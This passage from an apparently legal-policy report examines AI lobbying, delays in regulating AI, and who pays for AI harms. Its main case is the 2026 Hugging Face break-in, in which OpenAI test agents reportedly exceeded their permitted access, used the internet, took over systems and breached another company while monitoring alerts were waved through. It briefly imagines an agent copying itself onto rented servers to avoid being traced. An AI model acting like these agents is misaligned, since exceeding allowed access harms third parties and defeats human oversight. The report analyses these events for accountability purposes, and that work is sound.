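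Companies have spent heavily to influence AI policy. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O’Grady (2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2025, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of the activity. The count is broad, because it includes people who lobbied on data centres or self-driving vehicles and anyone who reported working on AI even once. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

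Lobbying spending by the leading developers rose again in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic spent a record $3.17 million between them in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. The number of lobbyists cannot establish that, because companies hire lobbyists when a legislature is considering a law. Heavy lobbying can therefore result from legislative activity as well as cause it to fail. Lobbyists also don't all want the same thing. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on, and the company was asking Congress for a law, although a weak one.

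Campaign money could have deterred politicians from regulating AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis which found that the two main networks of AI super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. Super PACs are groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections. The networks spent $21.3 million of the total supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's legislature. He lost in June. Although some of the money supported Bores, other politicians may have concluded that writing an AI bill was politically dangerous.

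That threat looked weaker by November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Senators did not know this when their talks stalled in September, so fear of campaign spending may still have influenced them. But the negotiators publicly disagreed about state laws and testing, and there is no direct evidence that the spending changed anyone's position.

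Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compiled the figures from the EU's transparency register. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) puts the combined lobbying budget of the technology sector's 23 biggest spenders at €73 million a year.

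LobbyControl also describes five workshops the Commission held while preparing its wider package of digital changes, including those to the AI Act. Of the 138 attendees, 114 were companies and only 9 were civil society organisations. This was a very one-sided audience for deciding whether to postpone a law, even though workshops on how to comply with it would probably attract many companies.

The two campaign groups have also argued that the package closely matches what large technology companies asked for, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. The match suggests that lobbying may have helped cause the delay, but it could also have arisen because companies and officials noticed the same problems. Companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta complained that the package fell "significantly short"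 and asked for a pause in the digital laws still to come, while the EU left its duties for general-purpose models in force.

### Fear of losing to other countries

American officials have often used competition as an argument against regulation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* notes that President Trump, Ted Cruz and David Sacks all argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. When the firm asked 1,741 registered voters about this trade-off in February 2026, they consistently preferred rules.

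The argument that rules would let rivals get ahead does not fit well with the belief that advanced AI is remote. A government that expected AI to remain a minor technology for decades would have little reason to fear a rival's lead of a year or two. Officials could doubt that AGI was near and still believe that AI already mattered for trade and defence, but their desire to beat rivals gave them a reason to put off rules however soon they expected AGI.

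Competition also affected the EU's liability directive. Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, points out that the Commission announced the directive's withdrawal on the day the US vice president, JD Vance, attacked AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Nannini thinks the timing suggests that the EU was moving towards American priorities, but EU officials denied this. In 2023 private investors put about $67 billion into AI in the United States and $8 billion in Europe.

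The speech is unlikely to have caused the withdrawal, because the Commission would have prepared its list earlier. Opposition within the EU also predated the new American administration. By October 2024 France was telling other member states that the directive "does not seem justified" and might do more harm than good. Belgium, Czechia and Austria also had reservations, and Czechia pointed out that no court cases had shown a need for the law. This opposition makes the Commission's stated reason, that it foresaw no agreement, more credible than the Parliament's timetable alone would suggest.

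### Missing standards and thin staff

The EU's official explanation for delaying its rules on high-risk AI has some independent support. The EU postponed the duties for which companies were waiting for harmonised standards, but it kept the dates for the duties on developers of general-purpose models, who could rely on a code of practice instead. If lawmakers had simply wanted to please the industry, they could have postponed both sets of duties.

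The documents that describe the problem are less independent of one another than they look. The European Commission drew the list of bottlenecks in its November 2025 proposal from its own consultations, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) refers to the Commission's consultations for the same list. The shortage of standards and guidance was real, but it also gave companies that wanted a weaker law a convenient argument. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE cited the shortage in calling for a pause, during which lawmakers could reconsider whether the AI Act worked at all.

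Understaffing probably slows enforcement more than it slows legislation. Under Recital 29 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise to do its work "within reasonable timeframes". The recital sets no number of posts and leaves funding to the EU's budget negotiations. In the United States, CAISI is also small for the work that members of Congress have proposed. But governments decide how many people to hire, so a shortage of inspectors can explain why a duty starts late, but not why the government didn't hire them in time.

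### Who decides, and who takes the blame

Both the US and the EU had disputes over which level of government should decide. The dispute in Congress over the 2025 moratorium on state AI rules did not simply follow party lines. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. In the EU, the liability directive's rules on disclosing evidence caused the most discussion among member states, according to Nannini. Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania had no comparable procedure for obtaining evidence early, so a common rule would have changed how their courts worked.

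Blame avoidance is harder to detect. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in his 1986 article *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. Politicians can keep a politically risky choice off the agenda, pass it to someone else, or join the winning side when their own position becomes unpopular.

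Some of the cases look like this, including Cruz's vote against his own moratorium and Polis's requests that others repair the law he had signed. In Europe, MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei complained in April 2025 that negotiators had dropped safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would cover them. By then the Commission had announced it would withdraw the directive, so neither law would contain those safeguards.

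Blame avoidance is a plausible motive, but almost any delay can look like it afterwards, and officials rarely admit to it. Delay is also politically risky, since voters say they want rules. A proper test would need to compare legislators who are about to face an election with similar legislators who are not, or compare legislators' positions in private talks with their recorded votes.

### Which explanation fits which delay

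For the high-risk duties, missing standards best explain which rules the EU postponed. They do not explain why lawmakers postponed those rules instead of, say, enforcing them gently at first, and the effect of lobbying on that choice cannot be separated from the effect of the missing standards. Disagreement among member states is the best-supported explanation for the withdrawal of the liability directive. The Commission's new concern with competitiveness probably made it less willing to keep trying, but both factors favoured withdrawal at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

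The dispute over state laws and the disagreement about who should test models best explain the delays in Congress. Lobbyists may have hardened positions on both without leaving any public trace. Colorado's delay is also hard to attribute, because Polis's concern about cost was the industry's complaint too, so his stated reason and the industry's influence would have produced the same delay. None of these theories is needed to explain why Canada's bill lapsed when it did, although they might help explain why it was still unfinished after two and a half years.

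The belief that advanced AI is remote is most plausible as a cause of delays before ChatGPT, but even in those years it is hard to distinguish from inattention. Internal drafts and minutes from the preparation of the 2021 AI Act proposal might show whether officials thought advanced AI was distant or never considered it.

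## Who pays for harm while the rules are undecided?

When lawmakers postpone a decision on liability, courts apply existing law. The injured person bears the loss unless someone else agrees to pay or a court orders them to. The law professor Weil (2025) wrote *The case for AI liability* to defend relying on the courts. He was replying to Kevin Frazier, who thinks it is premature to apply existing tort law to AI because norms for the technology are still forming. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil argues that liability law can adapt to new technology without new legislation.

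Adapting old law takes lawsuits, however, and many injured people can't afford one. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers. Suppose someone has lost $50,000, has a 40 per cent chance of winning it back and would spend $30,000 on the case. On average they would recover $20,000, which is $10,000 less than the case would cost. Uncertainty about the law adds to the legal bill and often lowers the chance of winning.

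### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the sequence of events in the table, mostly from OpenAI's disclosures.

| Date (2026) | Event | OpenAI's response |
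|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees test agents using the internet when they are not allowed to | Does not stop the tests |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Another alert shows that agents have taken over an internal system | Makes partial fixes and resumes the tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents take part in the break-in at Hugging Face | Does not notice |
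| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who is behind it | None |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirms that its models were involved | Announces this on 21 July |
| 23–29 July | Some of the models are still running | Shuts down the research models on 23 July and finds the last active copy on 29 July |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. OpenAI's later technical report added that the agents had run their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents had also accessed the accounts of other companies' customers.

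Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators, and it did not say what this cost. It also advised its users, who include more than 18 million developers, to replace their access tokens. If 1 per cent of those developers spent ten minutes doing so, they lost 30,000 hours of work in total, but each lost too little time to be worth suing over.

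Hugging Face has not sued either. *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (eNCA, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action "at this time". Two days later he called on lawmakers to update the law. As far as anyone has disclosed, Hugging Face is therefore paying for the clean-up. The incident is still useful for testing existing law, because much of what OpenAI knew, and when, is now public.

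### Was OpenAI careless?

Negligence is probably the strongest claim Hugging Face could bring. If, to use invented figures, stopping the tests would have cost $1 million and a break-in would have done $20 million of damage, then under the Learned Hand formula OpenAI should have stopped once the chance of a break-in passed 5 per cent. The warnings matter because each one should have raised OpenAI's estimate of that chance, and it had received three by the time it resumed the tests on 7 July.

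California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the complaint that opened the state's lawsuit. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own safety policies, which would help show carelessness if proven. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but only "with the benefit of hindsight". A court would ask what a reasonable company would have done with the information available in June.

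AI's opacity is less of an obstacle here than in the Law Commission's example of the household robot, whose makers had taken every reasonable precaution. Hugging Face would not need to explain why the agents behaved as they did, because it could point to the staff who let the tests continue. Even without such evidence, a court can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light.

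OpenAI could argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta have said that their models broke into real systems during testing. But common practice is not a complete defence in American law. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, Judge Learned Hand held the tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios. Few tugboats had them, but he reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an available precaution.

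The type of loss could be a bigger problem for Hugging Face. American negligence law often refuses to compensate purely financial loss when the defendant has not injured anyone or damaged property. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to reject claims from businesses that lost income because of a nearby gas leak. Hugging Face would have to argue that the takeover of its servers damaged its property, or that an exception applied. OpenAI might also try to reduce any award by blaming weaknesses in Hugging Face's security. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that people harmed by such an incident may also be able to sue the breached company, and that the defendants could then sue one another.

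The next victim will probably find it easier to prove that the harm was foreseeable. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the news agency AFP that showing a company could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". This is an advantage of leaving the question to courts, since each incident makes it harder for the next developer to claim it could not have foreseen the harm, but it doesn't help the first victim.

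### Product liability and chatbots

Product liability would be a weak claim for Hugging Face. It applies mainly to companies that put a product on the market, and the harm came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had not released. Product liability law therefore offers little recourse when a developer's model causes damage before its release. The EU's new product liability directive has a similar gap.

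People harmed by chatbots are in a better position. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue, including the product liability claims about the app's design. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

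The judge was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that the claimant's factual allegations were true and ask only whether the law could provide a remedy. She did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle this case and several similar ones, so no jury decided those questions and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may follow the ruling, but they don't have to.

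Claimants are now making the same argument against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's June 2026 complaint, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), alleges a design defect and a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Pleading both theories is a sensible precaution, because the negligence claims may survive if the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, and strict liability for the design may still succeed if it decides that ChatGPT is a product but that OpenAI was careful.

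States are suing too. Florida's lawsuit of 1 June includes counts of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November at least eight states had sued OpenAI over alleged harm from ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice and coaching people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI responded by pointing to the protections for children it had built into ChatGPT. The design argument may not cover all of the states' claims, because a particular piece of bad advice looks more like the chatbot's words than its design, and the Florida judge treated the two separately.

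### Could OpenAI answer for an agent as it would for an employee?

Under the rule of *respondeat superior*, an employer generally has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Weil said in the Transformer newsletter that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent "very differently, at least for now".

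An employer is liable under the rule only if the employee has committed a tort. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that this is a problem for scholars who want to extend the rule to AI agents. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so it cannot commit a tort for which its owner would be liable. LawAI favours giving AI agents their own legal duties over asking courts to pretend that a human had acted.

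In this case the ordinary rule may be enough, because OpenAI's human employees decided to let the tests continue. If they were careless, OpenAI is liable, and nobody has to decide whether an agent resembles an employee. Treating agents like employees would matter more after an accident in which every human had behaved reasonably.

Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A claimant must still prove every part of an ordinary claim, and the company may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

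All these claims also require a defendant whom victims can identify. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) points out that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. If an agent copied itself to a rented server and paid the bill from its own account, its victims might never find out who had launched it. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, accepts that nobody has yet documented such an agent.

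### Is testing such a model like blasting with dynamite?

American law imposes strict liability for a few activities that remain very dangerous even when everyone is careful. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example. If flying debris breaks a neighbour's window, the blasting company pays for the damage, however careful it was.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that courts should add advanced AI to the list of ultrahazardous activities, which carry strict liability. Developers say that their models are increasingly good at hacking and that no safeguard is perfect, so some risk to other people's systems will always remain. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciding what counts as careful AI development. Porcaro would let victims recover the whole loss from either the company that hosts a model or the one that uses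 it.

Porcaro acknowledges that his argument is not a "slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally reserved this rule for activities that risk physical harm (injury or damage to property). Stolen data and clean-up costs are hard to classify as physical harm. Courts also usually exclude activities in common use, which is why ordinary driving does not qualify. More than a billion people use AI, but hardly anyone tests hacking agents with their safeguards removed, so a claimant would do better to describe the activity as that kind of testing than as using AI.

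This claim is also in tension with a negligence claim. Evidence that OpenAI ignored warnings suggests that more care would have prevented the break-in, whereas strict liability is for dangers that care cannot remove. Nguyen and colleagues say there is "no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled". If they are right, Hugging Face has a stronger claim in negligence and a weaker one under the dynamite rule. It could still plead both and let the court choose.

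### Hacking without a hacker

Computer-crime law fits Hugging Face's losses much better than negligence law does. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prosecutors enforce, also lets victims sue, usually if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. Those losses can include the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems.

The CFAA's requirement of intent is the obstacle to holding a company liable under the Act for hacking by an autonomous agent. *AI Gone Rogue*, an August 2026 legal alert by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, treats whether a company can be liable in such a case as an open question. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* argues that it cannot, because every relevant version of the offence requires intentional access, even those that cover careless damage, so "there's no such thing as negligently hacking someone". Its author,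 who is not a lawyer, also rejects treating the model's purpose as the required intent, because this would in effect make the model a legal person.

This reading seems broadly right for criminal charges. Calo also doubts a prosecution would succeed, because he thinks the company would have to have been at least reckless. There is little precedent for civil claims. On 5 August a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win a CFAA claim against the AI company Perplexity, whose agents had entered Amazon customers' accounts. But those agents were working for human users, and no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI system breaks in without anyone asking it to.

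OpenAI's failure to notice the break-in is evidence of carelessness, which supports a negligence claim. But it also suggests that nobody at OpenAI knew the agents were inside Hugging Face, which makes an intentional offence harder to prove. A company that monitors its agents badly may therefore face less legal risk under hacking law than one that monitors them closely.

British law may have the same gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that Parliament passed the computer-misuse law in 1990, long before such agents existed. The law firm asks whether it should be an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed holding companies liable when their agents hack others.

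### The lawsuits and investigations

Public officials and a nonprofit have gone after OpenAI where Hugging Face has not. The table gives the latest reported step in each case.

| Who | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| US Senate subcommittee | Opened an inquiry into the incident |
| Federal Trade Commission | Confirmed in late September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible harm to consumers |
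| Fifteen state attorneys general | Told OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records |
| Alabama | Sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August |
| Montana | Opened its own investigation |
| Florida | Asked a court on 28 September to stop OpenAI developing models without independent oversight |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | Sued OpenAI on 29 September |
| California | Sued OpenAI on 16 November |

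The Iowa Attorney General (2026) led the August letter, whose signatories were all Republicans. They also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. The letter did not have the force of a court order, but the signatories warned that a court could penalise OpenAI for failing to preserve evidence.

LASST's suit was the first to test OpenAI's responsibility for the break-in. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges OpenAI's staff caused the access to Hugging Face "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one already strongly suspects. LASST uses this allegation to get around the knowledge requirement in California's hacking law. Wilful blindness may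 be hard to prove, because staff who knew that agents were reaching the internet may not have suspected that the agents would break into another company.

LASST also has to show that it was itself harmed. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on the "dozens of hours" its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the incident. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss in a medical association's case against an insurer. But section 1714.46 concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST's lost hours resulted only indirectly from what the agents did.

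OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, says his group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was doing nothing, which he attributes to "structural reasons". He did not explain those reasons to WIRED, but a platform that hosts models for the whole industry could reasonably hesitate to sue one of the largest developers.

California has a stronger position than LASST because its attorney general does not need to show a loss of his own. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that the whole public shares. Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. California courts have let local governments use it against lead paint makers, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid maker. Nuisance law is mainly a way to remove a continuing danger, so Bonta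 will want to show that what happened in July was not an isolated event. He says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by handing over little except public information and redacted messages. Pusateri says the company has been open, has published detailed reports and will keep working with the attorney general. An ordinary victim would struggle to get the evidence, since even a state with subpoena powers says it cannot. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine the incident, but their report did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked.

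LASST wants an injunction and its legal fees. California wants court-ordered changes, civil penalties and any profits from the practices it calls unlawful. Neither is seeking damages for Hugging Face, so the company could still have to cover its own losses even if both win. The evidence and rulings might still make it easier for the company to claim damages later.

### The word "rogue"

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned". They argue that an AI system's output results from human decisions, and that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved "risk building the company's defense for it". They would first ask who approved the tests, who loosened the safeguards and who ignored the alerts. Lawfare similarly criticizes OpenAI's first disclosure for not presenting the incident as negligence or as a badly configured test.

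The objection is good advice for investigators, because the most damaging evidence against OpenAI concerns meetings and alerts, and a lawyer could present most of it without mentioning how a model works. But Nguyen and colleagues go too far if they mean that the agents' behaviour is legally irrelevant. No one at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face, which could decide the case under a law that requires intent. In a negligence case, a record of unpredictable behaviour would count against the company, because it is a reason to be more careful.

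Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of, since investors may sue over one they left out, so the warning does not mean Anthropic expects to lose such a case. But it suggests that a leading developer cannot tell its investors who would pay for damage its agents cause.

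### Asking a court to halt development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, a step legislatures have not taken. Like LASST, they rely on California's law against unfair business practices. They cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

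Those warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but weaker evidence that developing the models is unlawful or unfair, since companies in many dangerous but legal industries give similar warnings. California courts may also decline to apply this law when a remedy would require them to settle complex questions of economic policy, such as whether to stop frontier AI development, because they prefer to leave those questions to lawmakers. Even a complete victory would bind only the companies in the case, so other developers could continue.

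Florida's request for an injunction is narrower and may have a better chance. A judge who would never halt an industry might require one company with a record of specific failures to accept outside oversight. Both cases would make a judge responsible for controlling frontier models, with no technical staff and only the evidence the parties chose to present. The nonprofits could reasonably reply that they went to court because Congress had not given the job to anyone else.

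### What insurers will not cover

A successful claim helps a victim only if the defendant can pay, and smaller companies usually need insurance to do so. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, wrote three exclusions for generative AI that insurers could choose to add to general liability policies from 1 January 2026. These policies are the ordinary cover that businesses buy against claims by customers and passers-by.

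| ISO form | What the policy no longer covers when it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate policies for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI broadly, as a machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts, and the customer is hospitalized. A general liability policy would normally cover the claim. If CG 40 47 were attached, the policy probably would not cover it, and the customer might win a judgment that the restaurant cannot pay.

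The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, to be added to policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet, so the filings are evidence that insurers feared AI risks, but weaker evidence that they had stopped covering them.

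Insurers are particularly worried that one faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $10 million, and the total will rarely be much higher. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for everyone or for no one, the average yearly cost is still $10 million, but the insurer now has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion in a single year, which could bankrupt it.

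Companies can still buy insurance for AI, but the largest developers have more trouble finding enough of it. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty AI tools in 2025 through the company Armilla. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the real figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Developers that rich can pay for many accidents themselves, but a small company that builds a product on their models usually can't.

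Victims can also insure themselves. Cyber insurance typically pays for investigating a break-in and restoring systems, whoever was responsible. If Hugging Face had such a policy, its insurer may have paid some of the bill. An insurer that pays a claim can usually sue the responsible party in its customer's place, so it might sue a powerful developer even when the victim does not want to. If the insurer doesn't sue, or loses, it will try to recover the cost through higher premiums, and other businesses will end up paying for part of the damage from OpenAI's test.

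## What would a decision on liability contain?

A liability statute would settle in advance who pays for an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, instead of leaving it to lawsuits and insurance policies. Its authors would have to make at least seven choices:

1. Who is liable: the model's developer, a company that adapts it, the deployer, the user, or several of them together.
2. Whether the claimant has to show fault.
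3. Who has to prove what caused the harm.
4. Which losses count, such as an injury, wiped files or a lost job.
5. Whether the statute covers a model that its developer is still testing.
6. Whether to cap damages.
7. Whether companies must carry insurance or otherwise show that they can pay.

Two American proposals differ greatly on these choices. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would create a federal right to sue over harm from any AI system. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, covers only catastrophes.

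| Choice | AI LEAD Act | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Mainly the developer, sometimes the deployer | Only developers of frontier models |
| Does the claimant have to show fault? | For careless design or warnings, but not for a defective product | No |
| Who proves causation | The claimant | The claimant, by default |
| Which losses count | Injury, property damage, financial and reputational loss, emotional distress | At least 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |
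| Testing before release | Doubtful | Covered |
| Cap on damages | None | None |
| Compulsory insurance | None | None |
| Time limit for suing | Four years from discovering the harm and its cause | Six years from discovering the injury |

### What strict liability changes

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million and reduces a product's expected harm from $50 million to $20 million. The developer has good reason to pay for it under either negligence or strict liability. Skipping it would be careless, so the developer would owe compensation under negligence, and strict liability requires compensation whether or not the developer was careless. The rules differ over the remaining $20 million of expected harm, which victims bear under negligence and the developer bears under strict liability.

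This difference can determine whether a developer releases the product. If the product would earn $15 million after the cost of the precaution, a developer liable only for carelessness would release it, even though the expected harm exceeds those earnings. A strictly liable developer would expect to lose $5 million and would not release it. But if the product would also bring $30 million of benefits to people who never pay the developer, strict liability would keep a worthwhile product off the market.

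The AI LEAD Act uses both rules. A claimant can win by showing careless design, careless warnings or a broken promise about the product. A claimant can also win without showing carelessness if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. Bexis (2025), writing on a blog about drug and medical device litigation, points out that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its design, like a car with a badly fitted brake. This probably matters less for AI than for cars, since copies of a model are normally identical.

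The ARCH Act would declare the "development, training, and release" of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, in the same legal category as blasting, so a claimant would not need to prove a defect. Porcaro wanted courts to take a similar step, but he notes that state legislatures could do it too, because tort law is state law. Deaths count towards the Act's hundred-death threshold if one developer's models cause them within 12 months, so a bereaved family might wait most of a year to find out whether the Act covers its claim.

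Other proposals are closer to negligence law. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would give both developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

### Who pays along the chain

Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer is liable like a developer if it substantially modifies an AI system or intentionally misuses it. It may also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. For example, if a clinic uses a start-up's diagnostic tool as intended, the tool injures a patient, and the start-up has gone bankrupt, the clinic could owe the patient everything the start-up would have owed. The clinic could then seek repayment from the start-up, but the start-up would have no money to repay it. This rule protects the patient and gives clinics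 a reason to check their suppliers' finances, but it is harsh on a small clinic that had no way of finding the flaw.

The bill is confusing about cases where the developer and deployer are both to blame. It would hold each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally lets a victim collect the whole amount from either party, so limiting each party's liability to the portion it caused seems to defeat the purpose.

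The ARCH Act exempts deployers, ordinary users and universities from its new liability, provided they are independent of the developer. But victims could collect full damages from any frontier developer in the chain, including one whose base model another developer fine-tuned, and the developers would then divide the amount among themselves. The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), covers ordinary accidents. It treats the developer as the manufacturer and would also let victims pursue distributors and deployers.

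Both the AI LEAD Act and the ARCH Act would restrict contracts that undo these choices. According to the ARCH Act's findings, frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to business customers, who have little ability to test the models. The Act would void terms that make a customer pay the developer's liability. The AI LEAD Act would bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts or terms of service.

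### Proof, and who may sue

A claimant under the AI LEAD Act has to show that a defect or carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. In a claim over careless design, the claimant also generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Showing this for an opaque model could require expensive experts, although a court could waive the requirement for a "manifestly unreasonable" design.

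The bill gives claimants some help in proving a defect. A court may infer a defect that nobody has identified if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and other causes do not fully explain it. A system that breaks a safety law counts as defective for the risks that law addresses, but complying with the law is not a complete defence. The withdrawn EU directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence. American claimants need this less because their courts already require both sides to exchange evidence.

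The bill covers many more kinds of loss than the EU's product directive. The job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring tool could claim for lost wages, and a freelance designer could claim for wiped work files. It is less clear whether a company could claim anything. The bill has a heading on harm to a "business or consumer" and defines a person to include corporations, but the section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that leaving companies off this list was a drafting mistake.

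### Testing, and actions nobody intended

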